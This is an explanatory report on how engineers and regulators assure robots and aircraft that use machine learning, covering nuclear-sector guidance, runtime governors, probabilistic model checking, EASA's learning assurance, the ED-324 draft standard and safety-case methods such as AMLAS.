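To decide which properties to check, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the way people qualify for the same job. A pilot's licence requires knowledge of the airspace rules, so an assessor can put the software through scenarios in which it has to apply them. But much of what a pilot needs isn't in any exam. For example, no regulation tells pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because a pilot would notice losing one. A developer has to think of such checks and write them down for the software, so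 hazards that nobody listed are again a problem.

These designs gave learning a subordinate role. Luckcuck and colleagues restricted it to narrow functions, such as classifying images, and the agent used the results as beliefs. They thought their design could also accommodate an agent that learns new plans, as long as both the agent and the software that produces explanations could access the stored plans. A learned policy doesn't obviously fit that exception, because a plan in their sense specifies when it applies and what to do, and no one can read either from a policy's parameters.

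### The white paper with the nuclear regulator

The hubs worked with different industries. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) reports on a FAIR-SPACE workshop where participants from the space sector described existing security rules as lacking and often ignored. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which checks the safety of any system on a British nuclear site. But ONR had no guidance specific to autonomous systems in 2020, and its general guides describe good practice too loosely to serve as a specification for a proof.

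Researchers, ONR staff and nuclear operators met at two workshops to work out what autonomy would change. They compared the hazards of four real or proposed robots, two for laser cutting and two for remote handling or maintenance, with and without a human in control. One worry was that if a robot breaks down, a person may have to go back into the place it was meant to keep people out of. The participants also found no standard good practice for building robots that can be thoroughly verified, so the researchers and ONR began drafting some.

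The result was a white paper from RAIN, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). Three of its six authors worked for ONR, but the paper is advice to developers, not regulation. It compares choosing how to implement a robot's decisions to choosing a programming language for a safety-critical system, where ease of verification should be a major factor. According to the paper, an agent is likely to be easier to verify formally than machine learning. It advises developers to use opaque statistical techniques only where necessary, and to avoid robots that go on learning after deployment unless there is absolutely no alternative.

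The white paper also advises against connecting a learned classifier directly to the robot's motors. A "governor", which is simpler than the classifier and easier to analyse, should check the classifier's output first. If the classifier on the waste-store rover labels the floor ahead as clear, the governor might compare that with a laser distance reading before it lets the rover move. The governor may need its own hardware so that one electrical fault can't disable both it and the classifier.

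The authors regarded traceability as crucial. An agent preserves it because an assessor can follow a requirement to the condition in a plan that implements it, then to the proof that the agent respects that requirement. For decisions, the proposal therefore kept most of what Vidot and colleagues found missing from trained networks.

The white paper recommends combining proof with simulation and physical tests, following a method that Webster and colleagues published in 2020. Each makes up for a weakness in the others. A proof can cover every case, but often only for a simplified version of the robot. Physical tests use the real robot in a real place, but engineers can never run enough of them. Simulation falls between the two in coverage and realism. For the rover, a proof might assume that it always stops within half a metre when ordered to halt. Thousands of simulated patrols could test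 that assumption, and a few dozen runs on a real floor could show whether the simulator models friction correctly. If the results disagree, the engineers find out which one is wrong, correct it and repeat the process.

The white paper cites some evidence that even crude simulation is useful. Sotiropoulos and colleagues took 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test and reproduced all but one in a low-fidelity simulator. This is encouraging, but they already knew which bugs to look for, and finding unknown ones in advance is harder.

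### A robot in a fuel pond

Two years later, RAIN researchers Anderson and Dennis (2023) tried to turn these principles into a safety case that ONR might accept. In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, they imagined a floating robot that surveys a storage pond, where spent reactor fuel lies under more than ten metres of water. They focused on the risk that the robot would hit the pond's walls or contents, and estimated that a collision would expose a worker to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation, less than the average person in Britain receives in a year from all sources.

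The robot navigates using a learned image classifier. Anderson and Dennis judged that safety claims could not be based on the classifier, so they designed two ways to prevent collisions without relying on it.

One safety device is a ring of "cat's whiskers" around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts power to the propellers. An engineer can calculate how often such a simple device will fail. But it is crude, because it can only stop the robot, whereas a more sophisticated device might steer it away. If the robot stops too often, the parts wear out and the operators may be tempted to switch the device off.

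The alternative is a rule-based agent that takes evasive action when it gets a warning from either the image classifier or a separate, conventionally developed sensor, such as an ultrasonic one. If the classifier misses a wall, the other sensor should still detect it. Model checking would establish that the agent responds properly to a warning.

In 2023, Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that operators could immediately use the whiskers, which contained neither learning nor a rational agent, but the rational agent would need better tools first. Its model checker was academic software that depended on Java rather than on a language and operating system suited to safety-critical work. They also knew of no tool that could check timing limits directly on an agent's code, so they suggested adding a timer that would stop the robot if the agent reacted too slowly.

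Their design shows that limiting learning to perception can work if a second sensor is available to check the classifier. Ultrasound can detect a wall about as well as a camera can, and more predictably. If the robot's job were to spot corrosion on a drum, there might be no simple sensor to compare the classifier with, and the agent would then reason correctly from a belief that nobody could check.

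### When the policy itself is learned

The approach is even harder to apply when the decisions are also learned. An end-to-end policy for the waste-store rover would turn camera images and radiation readings directly into wheel speeds. It would have no variable called `hot_B` and no list of plans, so the property about B would refer to things that don't exist in the program. A model checker could still run the network's code, but it would examine the same multiplications and additions that made code coverage useless.

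A developer can restore part of the structure by putting an agent above the learned policy. The agent chooses whether the rover goes to B or C, and the policy drives it there. The developer can still prove properties of the agent's choice, but a proof that the agent never sends the rover to B does not show that the policy won't drive it through B on the way to C.

In the white paper, the researchers advise developers not to hand such decisions over to learning if they can avoid it. When they can't, they should define beforehand what the robot must never do and have a verified monitor enforce those limits while the robot runs. The learned component can then find its own solutions within those limits. As Fisher and colleagues point out, nobody can verify that a system works correctly without enough information about how it works.

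This approach works well for a rover that visits four waypoints, because its decisions are few, people can write them down, and there is little to gain from learning them. It is less helpful for a robot hand that has to pick up unfamiliar objects, because engineers often turn to learning when they don't know how to write the rules. The white paper acknowledges that flexible and unexpected behaviour is sometimes the reason for developing autonomous software. In those cases the safety argument depends mostly on the monitor, and engineers have to decide how far to trust a robot whose decisions they don't understand.

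More recent work from the same group has moved in this direction. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulators and assurance bodies, for sectors including aviation, rail, shipping and nuclear power. In the nuclear example, a conventional control system drives the robot, and a formally verified agent watches for breaches of the safety rules and corrects them, whereas the agent in the 2022 design chose where to go. The evidence that participants wanted included tests to show that a robot's AI and its safety system are independent of each other.

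*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a similar robot, which patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store under the control of a "safety wrapper" with three modes. In Patrol mode the robot drives at full speed. If radiation passes a first threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution and slows the robot down. Above a second threshold, the robot stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. Outside Patrol mode the wrapper ignores commands from the operator, who might otherwise override it. A model checker explored all 209 states of the wrapper and confirmed that it never gets stuck and behaves deterministically.

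That kind of check treats every possible event alike, however unlikely. The researchers therefore also used *probabilistic model checking*, which attaches a probability to each event and calculates how likely an outcome is. One of the questions they put to the tool, PRISM, was:

P = ? [ F loc = 5 ]

F means "eventually", and location 5 stands for a forbidden zone, so the formula represents the probability that the robot eventually enters one. If a patrol had three moves and each carried a 1% risk of straying, that probability would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The full model also includes radiation and a battery that runs down, either of which can end the patrol early.

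Writing the right formula is harder than it looks. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers the emergency stop. The formula beside it is:

P ≥ 1 [ F (rad = 2 & sw = 2) ]

This formula requires that the robot is certain to be in emergency mode at some point while radiation is critical. A patrol that never met critical radiation would violate it, and a robot that ignored the first alarm but obeyed the second would satisfy it. A formula may not express what its author meant, even in a small, readable system.

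"Continuous" in the title refers to keeping the evidence up to date. Whenever someone changes a property, a software tool reruns PRISM and rewrites the matching part of the robot's safety argument. Monitors are also meant to reopen parts of that argument if the robot meets conditions its designers had assumed would not occur. In 2025 only the design-time part existed. The researchers left monitoring robots in use and handling components that learn to future work.

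Two of the group's methods can still work for learned policies. A run-time monitor compares a robot's behaviour with a written requirement, so it works whether code or a network chose the action. For the warehouse robot, it needs only the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Probabilistic model checking can treat a policy as a source of errors at a given rate, without examining its internals. Somebody still has to measure that rate under conditions like those the robot will meet, and for very rare errors this raises Butler and Finelli's problem again. Proofs about an agent's beliefs and intentions, and explanations drawn from its plans, don't work for learned policies because they need a program that contains beliefs, intentions and plans.

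### What the nuclear regulators published

The nuclear regulators accepted the idea of a governor more readily than they accepted learning. The Canadian, British and US regulators had worked together informally on new technologies since March 2022, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. In September 2024 they jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). ONR's announcement, *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), called it the first set of AI principles that nuclear regulators from different countries had produced together. Andrew White of ONR, one of the paper's principal authors, had also worked on the RAIN white paper.

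The joint paper defines AI as technology that learns from data or experience, and adds that a system can be autonomous without AI. A hand-written rational agent would therefore not count as AI under this definition. The paper sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and by how much they do without human involvement. The hardest cases are systems whose failure could be serious and whose output nobody has time to check before the system acts on it. Such a system must either work properly or have other, more robust components to limit the damage.

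The regulators wrote that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. Trust may therefore have to come from the surrounding design. Conventional systems can limit the AI's outputs, and if every output within those limits is safe, an unexpected failure may do no harm. They also advised using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI.

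This isn't a ban. If a robot takes over work in a glove box (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material), the radiation dose that workers avoid may far outweigh a negligible risk that the robot will damage the cabinet. But the paper is explicitly neither a set of requirements nor official guidance, and a system that satisfies one of the three regulators may not satisfy the others.

ONR then commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to plan further research. The resulting *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) judged that the British nuclear industry was still in the early stages of the plan's first phase. It recommended working out how to assess systems with limited control before attempting fully autonomous ones. It graded systems by how much authority they have, and mentioned only as an alternative a division into reactive, rule-based and principle-based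 systems, much like that of Fisher and colleagues.

Adelard also identified a weakness in relying on governors. Conventional monitors can easily detect some failures, but others are harder to catch because the output is wrong but plausible. A governor will stop a rover from driving at twice its permitted speed, but it won't intervene when a classifier reports that a cracked drum is sound or when a policy chooses a bad route that is permitted.

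ONR's own trials have so far focused on perception. In a seven-month project completed in the spring (ONR, 2026), regulators and nuclear companies examined two proposed uses of AI in detail before anyone applied for approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that the participants found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, though the report is not a formal regulatory position. The project aimed in part to move gradually towards systems with more autonomy and more serious consequences if they fail, but both examples used supervised learning to interpret images.

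The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded in a review published in October 2024 that its existing framework was generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. In November 2026, the NRC described a follow-up to the joint principles, a project with France and Germany on software that helps regulators analyse written reports of incidents at nuclear plants.

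## Extending the development process to data and training

Even if every decision stays in readable code, somebody still has to approve the learned classifier that feeds it. Anderson and Dennis avoided the question of how to do this by giving their robot a second sensor. Aviation regulators have tried to answer it by extending the existing process of planned work, records and independent checks to data and training.

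The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this *learning assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must then meet its requirements, handle data it has not seen and tolerate disturbances.

EASA became slightly less ambitious as it worked out the details. In a 2021 draft quoted by Aviation Today (2021), it described the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that training on samples would carry over to new data. The first full version, published that December, covered only systems that assist a person. By the second issue of its concept paper, in March 2024, EASA was asking for "an adequate level of confidence" instead of guarantees.

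### The W-shaped process, applied to a runway detector

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. They work down the left side from broad requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each level against what they wrote for it. EASA's W-shaped version puts two Vs side by side. In the first, the developer prepares data, trains a model and checks it. In the second, the developer converts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and checks it again.

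One of EASA's examples is a visual landing guidance system it studied with the company Daedalean. In a simplified version, a camera on the nose of a small aeroplane takes ten pictures a second, and a network marks the four corners of the runway in each one. Ordinary software uses the corners to work out whether the aeroplane is on the right path and shows the pilot the answer.

As before, work starts with requirements. One might be that the network must place every corner within five pixels of its true position in at least 99.9% of images. The developer also defines the operational design domain by listing parameters and their ranges, such as distance, height, sun angle, brightness and the blur that vibration causes. These ranges can be narrower than those for the whole system. If pilots may use the system in rain but the network works only in dry weather, something else has to detect rain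 and withdraw the guidance. Further requirements cover the data, including their origin and the accuracy of the labels.

An assessor can read all of these documents, and experts review them before the work continues. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define the operating domain, although learning assurance depends on it. It proposes a standard table format for the definition.

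The developer then collects images, has people mark the corners, and divides the marked images into three sets. The developer uses the training set to adjust the network and the validation set to choose between versions, and leaves the test set unused until the end. EASA wants the data to be complete, representative, accurate and independent.

To check completeness, a developer can divide the operating domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges. Five parameters with ten ranges each give 100,000 boxes, so a million images would average ten per box, and an empty box would mean that the data had no images of that combination. To check representativeness, a developer can use a statistical test to compare, for example, the spread of sun angles in the data with the spread expected in service.

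These checks work only for parameters that someone has listed. A canal may look like a runway from two kilometres away, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background. The concept paper draws on MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning whose final report EASA published in May 2024, and concludes that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work, case by case.

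The test for independence is also weak, because it allows near-duplicates. EASA asks that no data point in the test set also appear in the training or validation set. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart count as different data points, but training a network on one is practically the same as training it on the other. A careful developer would keep whole airports out of the training data and test on those.

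Traceability is still required, but it now means that the developer must be able to follow each image back to its source through every crop and correction, and to reproduce each operation. This can show why a batch of labels was wrong, but it doesn't link a requirement to the part of the network that meets it.

Before training, the developer records choices such as the type of network, the training algorithm, the acceptable results and the *loss function*, which is the score that training is meant to reduce. For the runway detector, the loss might be the average distance between the marked corners and the true ones. The developer must also confirm that the system can't keep learning in service, because EASA's 2024 guidance rules that out.

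The hardest requirement at this point is a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development. Such a bound has the form:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

G is the gap between the two error rates, ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance that the gap turns out larger. One classical bound depends on how flexible the model is:

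G < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training images, and d measures how complicated a set of patterns this type of model can fit. With ten million images and a d of one million, which is modest for a neural network, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Reducing that maximum to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that for large models these bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

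It therefore also allows bounds calculated from the test phase, which don't depend on the model's size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on m independent images shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most √(ln 20 / (2m)) above the measured one. For 100,000 images, that margin is 0.4 percentage points. If the network makes no errors on those images, a sharper calculation puts the true rate below 0.003%.

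Even that is far from showing that the aeroplane will get good guidance on every flight. A three-minute approach contains 1,800 images, so at an error rate of 0.003% the network could still get one wrong about every 19 approaches. Ordinary software can discard a single bad frame among good ones, but low sun might spoil every frame for ten seconds. Neither bound accounts for *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used in development and the data the network receives in service.

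Next, the developer trains the network and measures it on the test set. The network has to meet its requirements and be robust in poor conditions. It also has to be stable, so that a slight change in brightness doesn't move its estimate of a corner across the picture. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA wants this evidence for the entire operational design domain, including rare and extreme cases. The first V ends with a trained model and a record of its test results.

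In the second V, the developer converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, perhaps by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and tests the result. This addresses the discrepancies that Bezzecchi and colleagues worried about. People independent of the developers also review the data and the training. Engineers then return the finished component to the conventional process and test it as part of the landing system.

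### Where a policy trained by reward stops fitting

Now suppose a network takes the same pictures but lands the aeroplane itself, having learned to do so by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The developer can still write requirements for it and list the conditions in which it should work, but the data step no longer fits.

The developer has no fixed collection of images to inspect, because the policy's actions determine which images it receives next. Early in training the images show the ground from strange angles, and later they show mostly tidy approaches. The developer could count the simulated frames in each box, but the counts would change with every version of the policy. The boxes for recovery from a bad approach would also empty as the policy improved, although an assessor would most like to know about those situations. Nobody can label the frames with correct answers either.

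*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for assuring machine learning, and notes that its step of generating data sets from data requirements does not apply directly. If the developer uses a simulator, the requirements apply to the simulator instead, which must reproduce real-world dynamics accurately and cover the operating environment adequately. This is harder to show for a simulator than for photographs of, for example, a runway in real fog, because the simulator contains only what its programmers knew about fog. The simulator must also predict how an aeroplane will respond to a gust just above the ground.

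In reinforcement learning, a reward function replaces the loss function, and an assessor can learn less from reading it. Suppose a landing earns 100 points, minus one for every metre from the centreline, and breaking off the approach to try again loses 20 points. A gust leaves the aeroplane 15 m from the centreline, at the edge of a narrow runway. Landing there scores 85, while going round and then landing perfectly scores 80, so training favours the dangerous landing. The developer may not have noticed this when choosing the numbers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* advises assuming that the reward function provides minimal information about the policy's overall behaviour.

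The test-phase bound can still work if the developer counts landings instead of images. A hundred thousand independent simulated landings without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails on fewer than about three in 100,000. But the result would apply only to the simulator's mixture of winds, runways and lighting, and the developer would need separate evidence that real landings are similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini's main doubt about simulated testing in 2011 was also whether it was similar enough to real operation.

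A policy trained by imitation is a borderline case. If the warehouse robot learns from recorded observations, each labelled with what the operator did, this is formally supervised learning, and a developer can carry out every step of the W. But when the robot drives itself, each small error takes it slightly off the path the operators drove, where the scenes look less like the recordings and the next error is more likely. A test on recorded scenes can't reveal this drift, because the robot doesn't move during the test. Even without drift, a policy that is right 99% of the time and makes ten decisions a second will make a mistake every ten seconds on average.

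Before EASA filled the gap for reinforcement learning, *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposed guidelines that depend on how critical and autonomous the application is.

### The draft industry standard

EASA's concept paper sets objectives but relies on the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee for many of the methods. The committee's draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is built around the *machine learning constituent*, a bounded set of one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers and assessors treat the set as a single entity.

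This boundary lets engineers use the new standard alongside the existing ones. Above it, they use ARP4754, the standard for aircraft systems, to decide what the landing system must do and how severe its failures could be. They then assign the relevant requirements to the constituent and follow the new standard for the data, training and model checks. Software without machine learning still follows DO-178C, and hardware without it follows DO-254.

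The constituent can be larger or smaller than an ordinary piece of software. For the runway detector, it might include a graphics chip, the network and the conventional code that resizes each picture. It could also be just a small network within a larger program. In both cases, the committee wanted to fill a gap without changing standards that already worked.

When SAE International & EUROCAE presented the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025, they described strict limits for the first issue:

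- developers must train the model by supervised learning, before deployment;
- the model must not adapt in service;
- the constituent can be no higher than Level C;
- the standard leaves out information security and human factors.

The standard is meant for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Before using it, engineers must assess what would happen if the function failed. A runway detector that helps a pilot who can see the runway might be Level C. The same network guiding an autopilot through fog might be Level A. In that case the standard could not be used, however well the network performed.

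For aircraft, the draft's ceiling matches what EASA said in 2024 it would initially accept for supervised learning. For air traffic management software, the draft goes one grade higher than EASA did. It defers reinforcement learning to the second issue, but this limit applies to how a model learns, not what its output does. A policy trained by imitation might therefore qualify if its failure were no worse than Level C allows.

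The first issue had still not appeared by mid-2026. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

### From guidance to rules

EASA can apply the contents of a concept paper to individual projects, even though the paper is not law. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already doing so through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules don't adequately cover. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority also consulted on a special condition for machine learning, explaining that the specifications for small aeroplanes were inadequate for such systems.

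EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 to turn the guidance into general rules. The proposal responds to the EU's 2024 AI Act and contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, was based on the 2024 concept paper.

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions and acts on them. At Level 2, it may choose and carry out actions while a person watches and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or isn't involved. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D. The runway detector is Level 1, and the landing policy would be Level 2 or 3, depending on what the pilot does.

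Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes both supervised and unsupervised learning. In unsupervised learning, a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA had less confidence in the available checks for unsupervised learning, and in 2024 it would initially accept such components only at assurance Level D. The framework will later extend to reinforcement learning.

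The public comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. This version further extends the guidance to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026).

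| Document | What it is | Training methods covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | EASA guidance | Supervised, and an initial treatment of unsupervised | Published March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed EASA rules | Supervised and unsupervised | Comments closed March 2026 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | EASA draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning | Comments closed August 2026 |
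| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Industry standard | Supervised | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of Issue 03's opening chapters, describes how EASA extended the framework so that developers must account for the scenarios and knowledge that shape a model as well as its data. For the landing policy, the scenarios would presumably include the winds, runways and faults in the simulator. Since developers can't trace each output to a requirement, EASA treats the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor could confirm that a landing took place within the declared wind and visibility limits, but that would not explain why the policy landed at the edge of the runway.

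Issue 03 also proposes two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. A person can supervise remotely and step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent oversight system can do the job of an attentive human. For a policy that acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, much of the safety case would depend on the oversight system.

Another proposal would let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one, but only after the developer shows that the system makes operations safer overall, and never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also collect evidence from "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real data. The proposal could help a learned policy whose benefits are easier to measure than its inner workings. But EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

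### The American and automotive versions

The FAA has worked from particular applications towards general rules. Its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, published in 2024, distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which changes in use. The FAA planned to start with lower-risk applications, work out what evidence each one needed, and use the experience to develop broader methods. The altitude-recommending network from Cofer's company is an example. This approach lets a developer with a simple application make progress before a general standard exists, but agreement on one cruising-altitude network is little help in deciding how to approve a landing policy.

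Car makers have had their own guidance since December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800. It covers AI in road vehicles and works alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Like learning assurance, it includes requirements for data sets and checks on the trained model. Developers must also argue, with evidence, that errors in the AI will not create unreasonable risk. They therefore have to explain why the completed work is enough for that particular vehicle.

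### Does a good process show safe behaviour?

A developer could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a dangerous component. The records might show that the developer collected a million images carefully, but not how the network will respond to a new image. Critics had made a similar complaint about ordinary software, but its reviewers could at least read the finished program.

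The joint committee replies in part that its standard does examine behaviour. In its presentation, it describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers decide at system level how many errors the aircraft can tolerate, and the trained model must stay within that limit. The limit can be looser if the pilot can see the runway and would notice a wrong display. Once deployed, the model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A detector that misplaces a corner in one image out of a thousand can therefore be "correct" if its requirement allows that many errors.

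This reply is partly persuasive. A measured error rate is more direct evidence of behaviour than a record of how carefully someone wrote the code, and DO-178C sets no such rate for software errors. But the developer can only show that the model meets the threshold in situations that resemble the test data. As *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out, no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space, so statistical tests alone don't satisfy EASA's objectives. EASA expects that developers may not be able to understand a model's inner workings well enough, and a separate part of its framework covers how to manage the remaining risk.

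The committee also responds with caution, allowing only fixed models, capping them at Level C and demanding more evidence as the possible harm increases. The cap matters because testing could show much more at Level C than at Level A. In the FAA's table, the allowed rate for a Level C failure is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 hours without a failure. A manufacturer with a large fleet might conceivably collect that many hours, but Level A would take three billion. Neither EASA nor the committee requires such long tests, but at Level C, experience in service could at least expose a bad estimate of the failure rate within a few years.

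The cap also suggests that much of the objection is right, since the committee would have less reason to exclude the functions where safety matters most if a well-run learning process were enough to establish safety. EASA's stated reasons are that it has little experience of the guidance in operation and that nobody yet has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Its position is sensible for a runway detector used by an alert pilot, but offers much less to the developer of a policy that lands the aeroplane alone, because a bad landing can kill everyone on board.

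## Arguing safety case by case

EASA and the joint aviation committee kept a prescribed process but rewrote its steps. Other safety engineers, many of them at the University of York, thought that learning was too new and too varied for a fixed list of techniques. They wanted each developer to argue why a particular system is safe in a particular setting, using whatever evidence suits it. Engineers call this structured argument and its evidence a *safety case*.

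Safety cases are much older than learned policies. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces them to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railway developers have had to write them for many years, and Anderson and Dennis followed established nuclear practice when they drafted one for their pond robot.

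### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. *Evidence* is anything that bears on it, such as a test report, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. Broad claims rest on narrower ones, so the whole case forms a tree. For the warehouse robot, part of the tree might look like this:

```
Claim: the robot is acceptably safe in the aisles of this warehouse
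  Argument: the hazard analysis found three serious hazards,
            and the developer has controlled each one
    Claim 1: the robot stops before it hits anything
      Evidence: code review, traceability record, four tests
    Claim 2: the robot does not drop its load on anyone
    Claim 3: the battery does not catch fire
```

If a learned policy replaces the hand-written rule, the wording of claim 1 stays the same and only the evidence for it has to change. The new evidence might be thousands of simulated approaches to obstacles, some trials on the real floor and a separate laser sensor that cuts the power. A checklist that requires a code walk-through does not allow other evidence in its place. ISO 26262 contains both a safety case and tables of techniques, but the safety case was therefore easier to apply to learned policies.

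*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gave a further reason for preferring arguments to checklists. It described a *semantic gap* between what people intend a system to do and what its written specification covers. The gap widens when nobody can fully describe the surroundings, when the system is complicated, and when it takes over judgements that people used to make. All three apply to a self-driving car in a city. Showing that the car meets its specification is then not enough, so the developer has to argue from "first principles" that it drives safely wherever the stated assumptions hold. Burton and colleagues pointed out that learning only moves this difficulty, because although nobody has to write every rule down, the developer must still show that the learned behaviour is what people wanted.

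Engineers had already turned to safety cases when ordinary software first spread quickly into safety-related uses, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recall in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Aviation authorities were divided about doing the same for AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that called such a case "the most suitable method" for increasingly autonomous aircraft systems, but finds no explicit mention of the idea in EASA's guidance or roadmap.

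A safety case can make a claim more probable, but it rarely proves one, and its flexible form gives assessors no rule for how much evidence is enough.

### AMLAS and SACE

The best-known attempt to give developers more guidance came from York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. As Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Publications* shows, the programme also worked on driving, health care and inspection robots. In February 2021 its researchers released a method called AMLAS, described by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, which a developer of a pedestrian detector might follow like this:

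1. **Scoping.** From the hazards of the whole car, the developer works out what the detector must do. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, it must identify the people on or near the crossing and place them correctly.
2. **Requirements.** The developer turns this into something measurable, such as placing each person within five pixels of the true position, in every light the car will meet.
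3. **Data.** The developer decides what the images must contain, then collects them.
4. **Learning.** The developer trains several models, picks one and records the reasons.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on images its developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car and test it again there.

At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a *pattern*, a ready-made part of the argument with blanks for the details. The completed patterns together form the component's safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete case for a pedestrian emergency brake and reports that the process yields 34 items of evidence.

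Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS is more open about shortfalls. Its guidance gives the example of a road-sign reader that must handle 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Few developers could photograph them all, so they should identify the missing combinations and explain why these do not make the system unsafe, and the assessor can reject that explanation.

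AMLAS is also meant to keep developers from assessing their own models. The verification team collects images to test the model "to breaking point" and hides them from the developers. If the developers saw a photograph of a child half obscured by fog, they could train the model to pass on that photograph without improving it in fog generally.

AMLAS leaves the choice of tests open, so developers can use weak evidence as well as strong. The 2021 guidance lists DeepXplore's neuron coverage as an example of verification evidence, with only the caveat that it is not strictly analogous to code coverage. By then, Harel-Canada and colleagues had found that raising neuron coverage could make a set of tests worse. A developer could follow AMLAS faithfully and still present a neuron coverage figure, and an assessor would have to know the research to object.

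By 2025, engineers had used AMLAS for a satellite system that detects wildfires and for the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs to doctors treating sepsis. The AI Clinician was trained by reinforcement learning, so it is a kind of policy, although a doctor decides whether to follow it. Paterson and colleagues report that defining its safety requirements was a significant challenge because sepsis and the hospital setting are both complex and highly uncertain. They acknowledge that they still don't know how to set precise metrics for safety requirements or how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), written outside York, similarly argues that AMLAS does too little about changes in the operating environment, and proposes an extension.

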